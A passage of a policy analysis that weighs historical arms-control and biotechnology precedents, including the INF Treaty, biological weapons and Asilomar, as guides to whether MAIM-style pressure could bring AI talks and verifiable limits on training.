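The arms-control treaties of 1922, 1972 and 1987 and the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 are a better guide to whether pressure can lead to talks than the nuclear programmes of weaker states. The rivals were all great powers, and in each case pressure plausibly helped bring about negotiations.

The most serious objection is that the coercer in the three treaty cases threatened to build weapons, whereas under MAIM it would threaten to damage its rival's AI projects. A state that faces a larger fleet can count the ships and decide what a deal is worth, but a state that discovers sabotage can't be sure what else its rival has tampered with and may respond by hiding its work.

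The answer depends a good deal on which cases we use. With the would-be nuclear states, talks look possible but seem to require substantial offers, like those North Korea, Libya and Iran all received. With the Anglo-German naval race, pressure looks counterproductive. Together, the cases suggest that pressure can help persuade a peer to negotiate, but there is no known case in which sabotaging a peer's technology did so.

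#### Reaching a limit that inspectors can verify

Verification depends mostly on the technology, so the table's likeness scores are more useful for this link. The INF Treaty is a much better guide to bargaining over AI than to inspections, because missiles had little civilian value and few factories made them. Someone who applies the whole treaty to AI will be too optimistic about verification.

The choice is then between comparing AI to biological, anti-satellite and cyber weapons and comparing it to nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe found no verified agreements in the five cases in their "dead zone", but two with intrusive inspections in the six cases in the zone that includes nuclear technology. Moving AI from the first group to the second therefore raises the past success rate from zero to a third, even though the threat is the same. The samples are tiny, but no other change of comparison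 makes as much difference.

The main objection to the dead-zone comparison is that AI data centres are visible. However, the work done inside them is hidden, which is the main objection to the nuclear comparison. Which comparison fits better depends on the proposed limit. Checking a cap on very large training runs is closer to nuclear inspection, as long as the most advanced models need huge clusters. A ban on automated AI research, the activity MAIM is mainly meant to prevent, is closer to a ban on biological weapons research, because the forbidden work looks much like the permitted work.

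### A check against RAND's comparisons

Vermeer asks a different question, how governments should govern AI in general, and compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. His criteria are whether a technology is dangerous, has both civilian and military uses, is hard for newcomers to develop, and depends on physical things that governments can control.

He also concludes that no single comparison fits. Nuclear-style governance would suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he considers genetic engineering a better model.

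The table above omits his criterion of difficulty for newcomers. Frontier AI is currently very expensive, so adding this criterion would raise the score for would-be nuclear states from 3 to 5, while biological weapons would stay at 7. The four comparisons with wide civilian uses would still score highest.

Vermeer does not consider the balance of power or whether anyone used coercion, so his study cannot help in choosing cases about threats. But genetic engineering is a useful addition because it is a case of restraint without threats. In the early 1970s, biologists became worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they voluntarily stopped some of them. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community that broadly agreed about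 the dangers.

The Soviet government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time, so an agreement among scientists did not restrain the state. The norms among scientists also weakened as the field grew. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, in violation of his country's rules. Vermeer notes that AI developers, including many who had signed a 2023 call to pause their research, promptly ignored it.

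Vermeer's approach also implies that the best comparison could change. If the compute needed for a dangerous AI system keeps falling, a project that now resembles an enrichment plant could soon resemble a biology laboratory.
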